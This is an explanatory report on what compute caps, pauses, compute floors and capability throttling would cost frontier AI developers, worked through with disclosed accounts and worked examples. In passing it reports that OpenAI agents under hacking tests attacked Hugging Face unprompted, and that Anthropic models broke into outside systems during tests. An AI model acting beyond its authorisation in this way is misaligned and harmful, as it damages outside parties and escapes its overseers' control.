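# The cost of cutting compute and restricting capabilities at frontier AI developers

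## What can be limited, and what counts as a cost

Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Training takes very large amounts of compute, the work done by specialised chips, which developers measure in chip-hours, dollars or floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications). In 2026 employees of these companies, some of their chief executives and a few members of the US Congress called for limits on frontier development, mainly to give safety research time to catch up. Some wanted slower training, and others wanted a ban on the most powerful systems. Any such limit has a cost, which depends on the limit and on whose losses are counted.

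### Training, research compute and inference

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a deliberately simplified account of how a model is made in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A developer builds a large computer, uses it to pretrain a model on a very large body of data, and then applies other techniques to draw out the abilities the model has acquired. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this second stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that progress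 increasingly comes from techniques developers apply after the initial training, such as letting a model use more compute while it works out an answer.

Inference means running a trained model, as when a chatbot answers a customer's question. Developers also use inference in their own research, so it is useful to distinguish external inference, which serves outside customers, from research compute, which the company uses to build better models. Research compute covers more than training. It includes running experiments before a large training run, generating synthetic data with one model to train another, running AI agents that do research work, and the final training run that produces the released model.

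These uses compete for the same chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives an example from 2025, using figures from Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of that year, and a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied about half of them for three months. Josh You thought this "would be pretty irresponsible", because the company needed the chips to serve customers and run experiments. So a developer already gives up other uses of its chips whenever it starts a large run, and a legal limit changes what it gives up.

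### Four kinds of limit

The simplest rule to write down is a cap on the number of operations used to train any single model. A developer who stays below the cap loses nothing. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Anthropic had earlier named the same figure as the point where regulation should start. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that the count includes reinforcement learning, and another commenter adds that the largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have cost Anthropic little and slowed it little on most of its 2026 models.

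A limit can also apply to the result of a training run. Pachocki proposes common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a pretrained model predicts text (lower is better), together with other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached an agreed milestone. Kaplan objects that reinforcement learning can raise a model's abilities without changing its perplexity. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result, with a loss of 0.876 against 0.902 for o3, but o3 scored higher on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, 149 against 137. A limit on pretraining alone would have stopped the weaker model first, and a developer under such a limit would have good reason to shift effort to reinforcement learning.

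A cut in total research compute closes that route, because it covers experiments, synthetic data, automated researchers and final runs. The freed chips can stand idle, serve customers or run safety research. The proposals in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, are built around minimum shares for customers and safety research. A cut in compute does not cut progress in the same proportion. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, which researchers can keep looking for with fewer chips.

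A full pause temporarily stops all capability work, but people also use "pause" for much narrower measures. For example, UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed one run, the pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, while its smaller-scale research continued. That research will make up part of the lost time.

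Throttling restricts what a finished model will do, who may use it, or for what purpose, without reducing compute. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trains frontier models, described this approach when he said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as reported in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Throttling can also apply to a company's own use of a model. Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a model that "advances the frontier" to improve later ones, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, with an exception for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la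 IA de frontera*. The cost of such a wait is slower research, even if every chip stays in use and no customer loses access.

Pacing means controlling when developers build models above a given level of capability. These instruments serve that purpose, but pacing does not require a compute limit. Diario TI reports that instead of a compute cap, Amodei would prefer regulators to block the training or deployment of models that pass a capability threshold without a matching advance in safety.

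### Why the question became practical in 2026

Few companies can afford to work at the frontier. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. The commentator Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, now dominate progress. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies. Having so few firms makes a limit easier to administer, but it also means that most of the evidence on cost comes from the firms it would restrict. The number of firms could grow. The disclosure led backslashN to worry that if a leading model needs less than 10²⁶ FLOP, more organisations may be able to train one than regulators had assumed.

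Calls for a pause go back to 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says they made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones and nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Two developments changed his mind. AI had begun to do a growing share of the work of building AI, and in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents that were being tested for their hacking skills attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to.

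By then the demand had come from inside the companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that in April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, and that in June it called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. On 28 July employees of the leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories and records that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They turned to government because of the cost of slowing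 down alone. According to the text, which Jack Clark of Anthropic reprinted, each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to do so.

Amodei's September essay turned the idea into a three-step plan. Each developer would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the aim. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for legislation but still called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Some lawmakers want to go much further. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for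 AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026).

Opponents reply that the economic stakes are too high. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to AI and that a record one-third of US wealth is in the same shares. It also cites the fear that a slowdown in America alone would give China the lead. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The stock market figures show how much money is exposed to AI's fortunes, but they don't measure what a limit would cost, since they would be the same for a six-week delay as for a permanent ban. Estimating that cost requires specifying the limit, how long it would last, and how investors, customers and rivals would respond.

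### Five kinds of cost, and an invented example

Money spent on unused capacity is the easiest cost to see. Developers commit to chips well in advance, often through take-or-pay contracts, which they must pay whether or not they use the capacity. Opportunity cost is the value of the best use that a developer gives up, which can be far more or less than it spent on the capacity. Delay is how much later a given capability arrives. Lost company value is the fall in what investors would pay for the firm. Lost public benefit is what everyone else would have gained from having the better model sooner, and it would not appear in any developer's accounts. Amodei mentions a similar loss in his September essay, where he writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure came only a few years later.

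Suppose that a developer rents chips for $100 million a month on a take-or-pay contract and uses $60 million worth of them for research. A regulator halves its research compute for six months, which frees chips worth $30 million a month. Assume that research advances in proportion to compute, though real research probably does not. The developer then does three months' work in six, so its next model comes three months late. That model would have earned an extra $200 million of profit a month until a rival overtook it on a fixed date, so the developer loses three months of that profit. It can leave the freed chips idle or use them to serve the existing model to more customers, which would bring in an extra $35 million a month after other expenses.

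| Measure | Freed chips stand idle | Freed chips serve customers |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent on unused capacity | $180 million | $0 |
| Delay to the next model | 3 months | 3 months |
| Profit lost through the delay | $600 million | $600 million |
| Extra earnings from the freed chips | $0 | $210 million |
| Net loss to the developer | $600 million | $390 million |

In the right-hand column, the cut costs the developer $390 million even though no chips sit idle. In the left-hand column, the cut costs $600 million in lost profit. The $180 million of wasted rent is not an additional cost, because the developer owes it with or without the cut.

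Company value may follow neither column. It depends on what investors expect of all future years, and they may read a delay as a lost lead or as a sign of prudence. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its six-week delay, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, citing a Reuters report. A single morning's price is weak evidence, particularly as Amodei also proposed rules for the whole industry in the essay announcing the delay, but it does show that a delay need not bring an immediate fall in the share price. If the price does fall, adding that fall to the lost profits would count the same loss twice, because a share price already reflects expected profits.

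The dollar figures in the example are all private costs, meaning losses to one company and its owners. The cost to society counts everyone's gains and losses, so many private losses shrink or disappear. If the developer's customers buy an equally good model from a rival, much of the $600 million goes to the rival. Economists call this a transfer, because money changes hands but the total barely changes. Rent on idle chips is also largely a transfer, from the developer to the chips' owner. Society loses the work those chips could have done, minus the electricity saved by not running them. But if no rival has a comparable model, customers go without, and the loss to society can exceed $600 million because buyers usually value a product at more than they pay for it.

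None of these figures includes the harm that a limit might prevent. Amodei believes that if developers spent an extra year or two on safety before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. That benefit should be weighed against the costs, and an expensive limit can still be worth having.

Private and public cost can move in opposite directions. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits alone could lose a large part of its lead, while the public may hardly notice because a rival's model still arrives on time. If every developer waits the same six weeks, none of them loses ground to another, but the public gets a better model six weeks later.

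## What frontier developers spend their compute on

Estimating the cost of a compute cut requires knowing how much compute the developer was using before the cut, and for what. Developers rarely publish either. Outsiders can partly observe the compute used to train a released model, because developers sometimes publish the hardware they used or the length of the run. Estimates of the developer's other compute use start from that information.

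### The cost of one training run

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, costed the final runs of 41 models that were among the largest of their time. They start from chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. Charging a run with the full price of its chips would overstate its cost, since the chips go on to do other work. The researchers charge it only with the value that the chips lose while it lasts. Chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more per dollar, and the paper puts this loss at about 28% a year. If a chip came on the market *t* years before the run, then:

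value at the start of the run = purchase cost × 0.72ᵗ

hardware cost of the run ≈ value at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year. The last factor, 0.32, is slightly more than 28% because it is the initial rate of loss, before the shrinking value slows the loss. The difference hardly matters over a run of a few months. The purchase cost includes the server around the chip, and the researchers add 23% for the networking equipment that links the servers. They calculate the cost of electricity separately from the chip-hours, the power each chip draws, an allowance for cooling and power distribution, and the price per kilowatt-hour.

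A hypothetical training run on 10,000 chips for 90 days uses 21.6 million chip-hours. Suppose each chip cost $30,000, including its share of the server, and had been on the market for a year, so it was worth about $21,700 when training began. The run uses up about $17 million of the hardware's value, or $21 million with networking. If each chip draws 0.6 kilowatts, including cooling, and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds $1 million. The run therefore costs about $22 million, on hardware that cost $369 million to buy. Cottier and colleagues estimate a similar gap for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, with a final run that cost $40 million on hardware that cost $800 million to buy.

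A simpler method multiplies the chip-hours by the price of renting a chip from a cloud provider. At $2 an hour, the invented run would cost $43 million, nearly twice as much. Cottier and colleagues found a similar gap, on average, across real models. Public rental prices must cover the provider's profit and the hours when nobody rents the chips, while most frontier developers own their hardware or negotiate private terms. The researchers therefore expect the rental method to overstate what a frontier developer pays. Under both methods, costs have grown by a factor of about 2.4 or 2.5 a year since 2016.

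Compute is only part of what a model costs. One study of four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, found that pay for research staff, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of the total development cost. A developer still has to pay those staff if its compute is cut. Energy made up only 2% to 6% of the total, so switching off the chips saves little.

### Research beyond the final run

A final training run comes after many experiments and failed attempts. Cottier and colleagues allowed for these by assuming that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. They based this range on a few older models and on Meta's general AI infrastructure. It implies that the final run uses between 25% and about 83% of the compute spent developing the model.

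Later evidence points to a much smaller share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went to the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that never came out. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, then tested whether OpenAI was unusual. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had just gone public in Hong Kong, and their listing documents gave their spending on research compute. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from what is known about the models themselves:

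cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed of the chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's research compute spending, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 9.6% of OpenAI's. They assume that a chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00 and that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run reaches in practice. They assume lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time generating answers.

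The three companies differ greatly in size. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute over the year that Denain and Wu examined, and Z.ai spent $216 million. Final runs took a minority of the money at all three, which suggests a general pattern, but the exact shares are uncertain. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending went to one video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Z.ai's documents cover only the fees it paid to outside suppliers of compute, so if it also did research on its own machines, the true share that went to final runs is lower than 12.3%.

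These figures are shares of spending. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between jobs. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. A limit on FLOP would restrict final runs more than a limit on chip-hours or dollars would, even if both required the same percentage cut.

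### Anthropic's accounts

Far more detailed figures became public on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. The figures are the company's own, but it can be liable to investors for false statements in the filing. A week later it added third-quarter results in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The registration took effect on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). The compute figures below come from press and investor-research reports on these filings.

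Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) gives the same total, rounded, and reports $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) divides the spending between customers and research, using amounts from the filing and its own estimates.

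| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Disclosed |
| Serving paying customers (cost of revenue) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Disclosed |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $119 million | $640 million | Estimated by Tom's Hardware |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Estimated by Tom's Hardware |

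The last row is the total minus the two rows above it. By this calculation, about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, up from about 50% a year earlier. Tom's Hardware does not show how it arrived at its upper limit for the cost of free access, but this has little effect on the result. Even if free users had cost nothing, the remainder would rise only to $6.57 billion.

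The disclosed $2.38 billion is a bigger source of uncertainty. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides the cost among them. If the same chips serve customers by day and run experiments at night, Anthropic has to decide how to split their rental cost between the two uses. If a different but equally defensible rule moved a tenth of all compute spending from research to serving customers, the research share would fall from 66% to 56% with no change in how the chips were used.

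The remainder also isn't quite the same as research compute, because it includes Anthropic's internal use of Claude. Some of that use has nothing to do with building better models, such as a staff lawyer asking it to summarise a contract. These accounts don't split the remainder into final runs, experiments and safety work. A regulator who ordered Anthropic to halve its research compute could not work out the permitted amount from them.

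Research competes with paying customers for compute. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying that "customer demand exceeds available compute", so at least some of the chips used for research could have earned money instead. The 27% of spending that went to paying customers reflects how Anthropic chose to divide a scarce supply, and customers would have bought more.

### A baseline that moves

Anthropic spent $18.808 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of the year, up from $4.381 billion in the same period a year earlier, according to Sacra's investor-research profile *Anthropic*. It spent $9.863 billion of that in the third quarter, more than in the entire first half. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports the same increase of $14.4 billion, or 329%, based on the amended filing.

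Part of the third-quarter jump reflects higher prices. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the quarter's loss to $5 billion of capacity that Anthropic bought on short terms. The company buys such capacity when demand exceeds what it has reserved, and usually pays more per unit for it. None of these accounts divides third-quarter compute between customers and research, and the two-thirds share from the first half may not have lasted. If all of the short-term capacity served customers, research and internal use took at most 49% of the quarter's spending.

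Because spending grew so fast, the effect of a cut depends heavily on the quarter it is measured from. Sacra reports that Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its compute spending in the second quarter, which implies spending of about $5.6 billion in that quarter and $3.4 billion in the first. Halving third-quarter spending would have left $4.9 billion, still well above the first-quarter level. Freezing compute at the first-quarter level would have required a cut of about 66% by the third quarter. These comparisons are in dollars, and because short-term capacity costs more, the amount of computing grew less than spending did.

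Reported spending is also a poor measure of how much the chips are used. Anthropic records the expense as capacity becomes available to it, and much of that capacity comes under take-or-pay contracts. If a regulator ordered Anthropic to idle half the chips it uses, its reported compute spending might barely change.

### How little a cap on final runs would reach

A cap on the operations used to train any one model applies to what appears to be the smallest part of the budget. Halving OpenAI's spending on final training runs in 2024 would have cut about $250 million, or 5%, from the $5 billion it spent on research compute. Halving all research compute would have cut about $2.5 billion. A complete ban on final runs would have left about $4.5 billion for other research.

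The filing has no comparable figure for Anthropic, but a rough estimate is possible from OpenAI's spending. If final training runs took a tenth of Anthropic's $5.93 billion in research compute in the first half of 2026, as they did at OpenAI two years earlier, they cost about $600 million, or 7% of Anthropic's total compute spending.

A second calculation starts from a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. Denain and Wu's formula uses a chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run at the cap takes about 112 million chip-hours and costs $225 million. With their least favourable assumptions for pretraining, it costs about $560 million. The run would therefore have cost between 4% and 9% of Anthropic's half-year spending on training, research and internal use. Anthropic uses a different mix of chips, many of them newer, which probably makes the run cheaper.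 A large amount of reinforcement learning would make it more expensive. Denain and Wu are unsure of the utilisation during reinforcement learning, and give 5% to 20% in the body of their article but 1% to 10% in its appendix.

A cap on training runs could have a substantial effect even though final runs account for a small share of spending. Developers pay for experiments largely because they expect to use the results in a bigger run, and some experiments would lose their purpose if that run were illegal. A cap could also apply to very large experiments and unreleased models, which Denain and Wu do not count as final runs. But the figures do show that a cap leaves most of the research budget free. A developer could spend the money it saved on looking for better algorithms, and then train a more capable model without exceeding the cap.

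### What remains unknown about the other developers

OpenAI's compute split is known only from Epoch's estimate for 2024. Since then, reinforcement learning has grown, which would raise the share of final runs, and AI agents have taken over part of the research, which would lower it. No public figure shows which effect was larger. OpenAI's accounts for 2025 were leaked. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts total costs at $34 billion and notes that close to half went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. The payments do not show whether the chips were used to train models or to serve ChatGPT users. A filing for a share offering might settle the question, but OpenAI has postponed its offering to 2027.

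Google and Meta are harder to study because their data centres also run search, advertising and social networks. Their company-wide spending on chips and buildings is public, but it is almost no help in estimating how much compute goes to frontier research. The same problem arises with xAI, now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Tom's Hardware lists a contract under which it supplies Anthropic with Nvidia chips for about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, so counting all of xAI's chips would overstate its own research compute.

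## What idle or redirected chips cost

When a compute cut takes chips away from research, the developer goes on paying for most of them. Over the first weeks or months, the direct cost is:

cost = spending on the affected compute − expenses avoided − income from other uses

The first term is what the developer pays, while the limit lasts, for the chips it must take out of research. Expenses avoided are bills that stop when the chips stop running, such as electricity. Income from other uses is what customers or tenants pay to use the chips, minus the extra expense of serving them. If that income is large enough, the result is negative and the developer makes money in the short run.

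The formula measures the lost research by the price of the chips it would have used, but the research may be worth far more. The profit a developer loses when its next model comes late is another estimate of the same loss, so adding the two would count it twice.

### Why little of the bill is avoidable

Anthropic planned to spend at least $518 billion on AI infrastructure over a decade, according to its confidential prospectus, which Reuters saw in September 2026. Reuters reported in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* that about 80% of that, or $414 billion, was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. If Anthropic spends less with Google than it promised, it must pay Google the difference, and its agreement with Amazon has similar terms.

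The amended November filing gives a much larger total, which Rijo reports as $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion under deals with no fixed dollar amount, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). The 80% share applies to the earlier, smaller total and may not hold for the larger one.

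The main exception is a set of deals with xAI for Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware reports that either side can cancel them on 90 days' notice once their initial periods end in January and March 2027. That wouldn't help in a two-week pause, which would end long before the notice period did. In a six-month cut, Anthropic could cancel at the start and save about three months of payments, or $9.3 billion at the full rate of $3.1 billion a month. But it would have to give up the chips, and it might pay more to replace them later.

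Compute bought on short terms is easier to drop, because the developer can let the contracts lapse. Anthropic spent $5 billion on such compute in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its compute spending. The share of compute spending that a developer can avoid is close to zero if a limit lasts two weeks, but could be large if it lasts several months.

A developer that owns its chips has already paid for them, and they lose value whether they run or not. At the rate of depreciation that Cottier and colleagues estimated, a chip worth $21,700 loses about $130 of its value in a week. If the chip draws 0.6 kilowatts, switching it off for that week saves about $8 of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A developer that rents may not save even the $8, because if the cloud provider pays for the power and collects a minimum payment regardless of use, the provider keeps the saving. Daily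 Sabah (2026) reports that Anthropic's compute costs include some energy bills, but also cloud fees and equipment leases.

### Two idle weeks at Anthropic

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or about $230 million a week. If all of this compute stood idle for two weeks, Anthropic would waste about $460 million, or 5% of its total compute bill for the half-year. If electricity made up 5% of the spending and Anthropic saved all of it, the cost would fall by only $23 million.

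The same stop would have cost much more a few months later. Anthropic's compute spending reached $9.86 billion in the third quarter, or $0.75 billion a week. If two-thirds of that still went to research and internal use, two idle weeks would have wasted about $1 billion, or at most $0.74 billion if customers used all of the short-term capacity. The bill will keep growing, as about $70 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due within 12 months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). That averages $1.35 billion a week for all uses.

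These figures assume an unusually broad stop that would end every experiment and prevent Anthropic's own staff from using Claude. At first-half prices, a company that idled only a fifth of this compute for two weeks would waste about $90 million.

### Moving the chips to customers

A regulator could instead let the chips keep running but restrict their use. A compute floor, for example, reserves a minimum share of compute for a stated purpose. Suppose a floor had required Anthropic to use 70% of its compute in the first half of 2026 to serve outside users, both paying customers and free users of Claude.

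| Use of compute, first half of 2026 | Estimated actual spending | Spending under a 70% floor |
|---|---|---|
| Outside users, paying and free | At most $3.02 billion (34%) | $6.26 billion (70%) |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion (66%) | $2.68 billion (30%) |

The floor would have required Anthropic to move at least 36 percentage points of its compute, worth about $3.2 billion over the half-year. Research and internal use would have lost 55% of their budget. If the rule had counted only paying customers, Anthropic would have had to move about 43 points, or $3.9 billion.

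Anthropic would have put some of the redirected chips to use at once, since customers already wanted more compute than it could supply. It normally reserves capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and in the third quarter it filled the gap with the $5 billion of more expensive short-term capacity. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the main reason Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third.

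Chips taken from research could have replaced some of those purchases. If short-term compute costs 50% more than reserved compute, each dollar's worth of reserved chips moved from research to customers would save $1.50 of short-term spending. The formula gives a cost of minus 50 cents, so the developer's profit would rise at first. Anthropic could have made this switch without any rule. It instead paid the higher price to keep its research going, presumably because it expects the research to earn more in the long run.

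### Why average revenue overstates the gain

Anthropic had $16.29 billion in revenue in the first half and spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers, an average of $6.84 in revenue for each dollar spent. A simple estimate at that rate is that another $3.2 billion of serving compute would have brought in about $22 billion, more than doubling the company's revenue.

That is far too high, mainly because the next customer is worth less than the average one. A company short of chips has good reason to serve the most valuable work first, and it may have to cut prices to fill a large amount of new capacity. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. Revenue also depends on having a good model, which came from past research. The ratio would also change if Anthropic divided the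 cost of its shared chips differently.

The third quarter allows a rough check on the $6.84 figure. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the previous quarter, and its compute spending rose by about $4.3 billion. If all of the added compute served customers, each extra dollar spent on serving them came with $1.27 of extra revenue. If half of it did, the figure is about $2.50. The figure would reach $6.84 only if less than a fifth of the added compute served customers, which is hard to believe of a company that was buying expensive capacity to meet customer demand.

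This check could be off in either direction. The added compute was unusually expensive, which makes the return look worse than it would be for chips that Anthropic had already reserved. But some of the new revenue probably came from better models rather than extra capacity. Partner fees and marketing also took about 19 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half, by Tom's Hardware's figures, which would reduce the $1.27 to $1.03. On that low estimate, the redirected chips would bring in roughly what they cost, without the large surplus implied by the average to make up for the lost research.

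### When every developer redirects at once

A single developer can add capacity without much effect on the market price. If a rule applied to every frontier developer, all of them would look for customers at the same time. They could first serve people who were already waiting, but would then have to cut prices to attract more use.

How much they would earn depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, *e*, which is the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is constant, then:

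new revenue ÷ old revenue = (new capacity ÷ old capacity)^(1 − 1/*e*)

Suppose every developer starts with Anthropic's split and has to meet the 70% floor. Capacity for outside users then grows to 2.07 times its old level. With an elasticity of 2, the price falls by about 30% and revenue rises by 44%, which is about $7 billion before partner fees for a company with Anthropic's first-half revenue. With an elasticity of 1, the price falls by more than half and revenue doesn't rise, so the company earns nothing extra from its redirected chips and bears the full $3.2 billion. Both elasticities are invented, but they show that whether the company gains or loses can depend on this one unknown number.

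### What the chips would earn from tenants

Developers could also rent their spare chips to other companies, if their own contracts allow it, at prices that vary widely by chip. The H100, an older Nvidia chip, rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The newer B200 had an implied price of $9.52 an hour on 28 November, and the B300 had one of $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Implied prices may differ from what tenants pay.

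A developer therefore forgoes about $460 of rent a week on each idle H100, and perhaps $1,600 on each B200. Renting out 100,000 H100s for a two-week pause would bring in about $92 million at the transaction price. The developer would probably collect less, since few tenants want a large cluster for exactly two weeks. The closest match is interruptible service, which usually costs less because the provider can take the chips back at short notice. S&P Global Energy has begun to publish daily prices for both interruptible and ordinary rentals, because differences between chips, providers and contracts make comparable capacity hard to price.

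Chip rents rose steeply during 2026. The H200 cost 160% more to rent than in January, the B200 120% more and the H100 35% more, according to figures from the venture capital firm a16z in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Every model a16z tracked rented for at least 9% more than it would have if its price had fallen steadily over a six-year life. The firm invests in AI companies, but its data came from another company, Ornn. When rents are this high, depreciation understates the cost of an idle chip, because the owner misses out on the rent even though the chip may hardly lose value during a pause.

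Those rents could fall quickly under an industry-wide compute cut. Frontier developers are among the largest buyers of chip time, so limiting their research would reduce demand while putting more chips on the market. Rents could fall a long way before owners switched the chips off. Power for a 0.6-kilowatt chip costs about 5 cents an hour, and even with maintenance and other running costs, an owner would lose less by renting the chip at a low price than by leaving it idle. Today's prices are therefore a reasonable guide if one developer pauses alone, but not if all of them pause together.

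### Why some training clusters serve customers poorly

A large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so they sit close together on a very fast network. Most customer requests need only a small group of chips. A training cluster can answer them, but its owner then pays for a network that those requests barely use. Training can also run at any hour and far from any city, while customers want fast answers and send more requests at some times of day than at others.

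Security also makes it harder to switch chips between research and serving customers. OpenAI now cuts much of its research computing off from the internet, while computers that serve customers have to accept outside traffic. Moving a cluster from one use to the other may take weeks of engineering, so it makes little sense for a two-week pause.

The problem is probably smaller at Anthropic than at a developer with separate training sites. Anthropic runs its compute as one pool and uses its own software to spread work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). Its chips may still be hard to pass on to other users. Google's chips, called TPUs, are riskier to re-lease than Nvidia's because fewer users can work with them, according to a KBRA ratings analyst cited in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses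 $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). In one $63 billion deal to lease TPUs to Anthropic, their supplier Broadcom has promised to cover part of the shortfall if Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for too little. That guarantee could cost Broadcom about $43 billion, so the parties evidently took the risk of a poor resale price seriously.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, so the formula could in principle be checked against real cases.

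| Developer | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | Limited code execution returned "fairly quickly"; many workloads were still waiting on 18 August |
| OpenAI, announced in August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, announced in August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
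| OpenAI, from 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal inference with its frontier models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, after its models broke into outside systems during tests | Certain cybersecurity tests and higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks |
| Anthropic, disclosed in October | The start of training for a new advanced model | More than a month |

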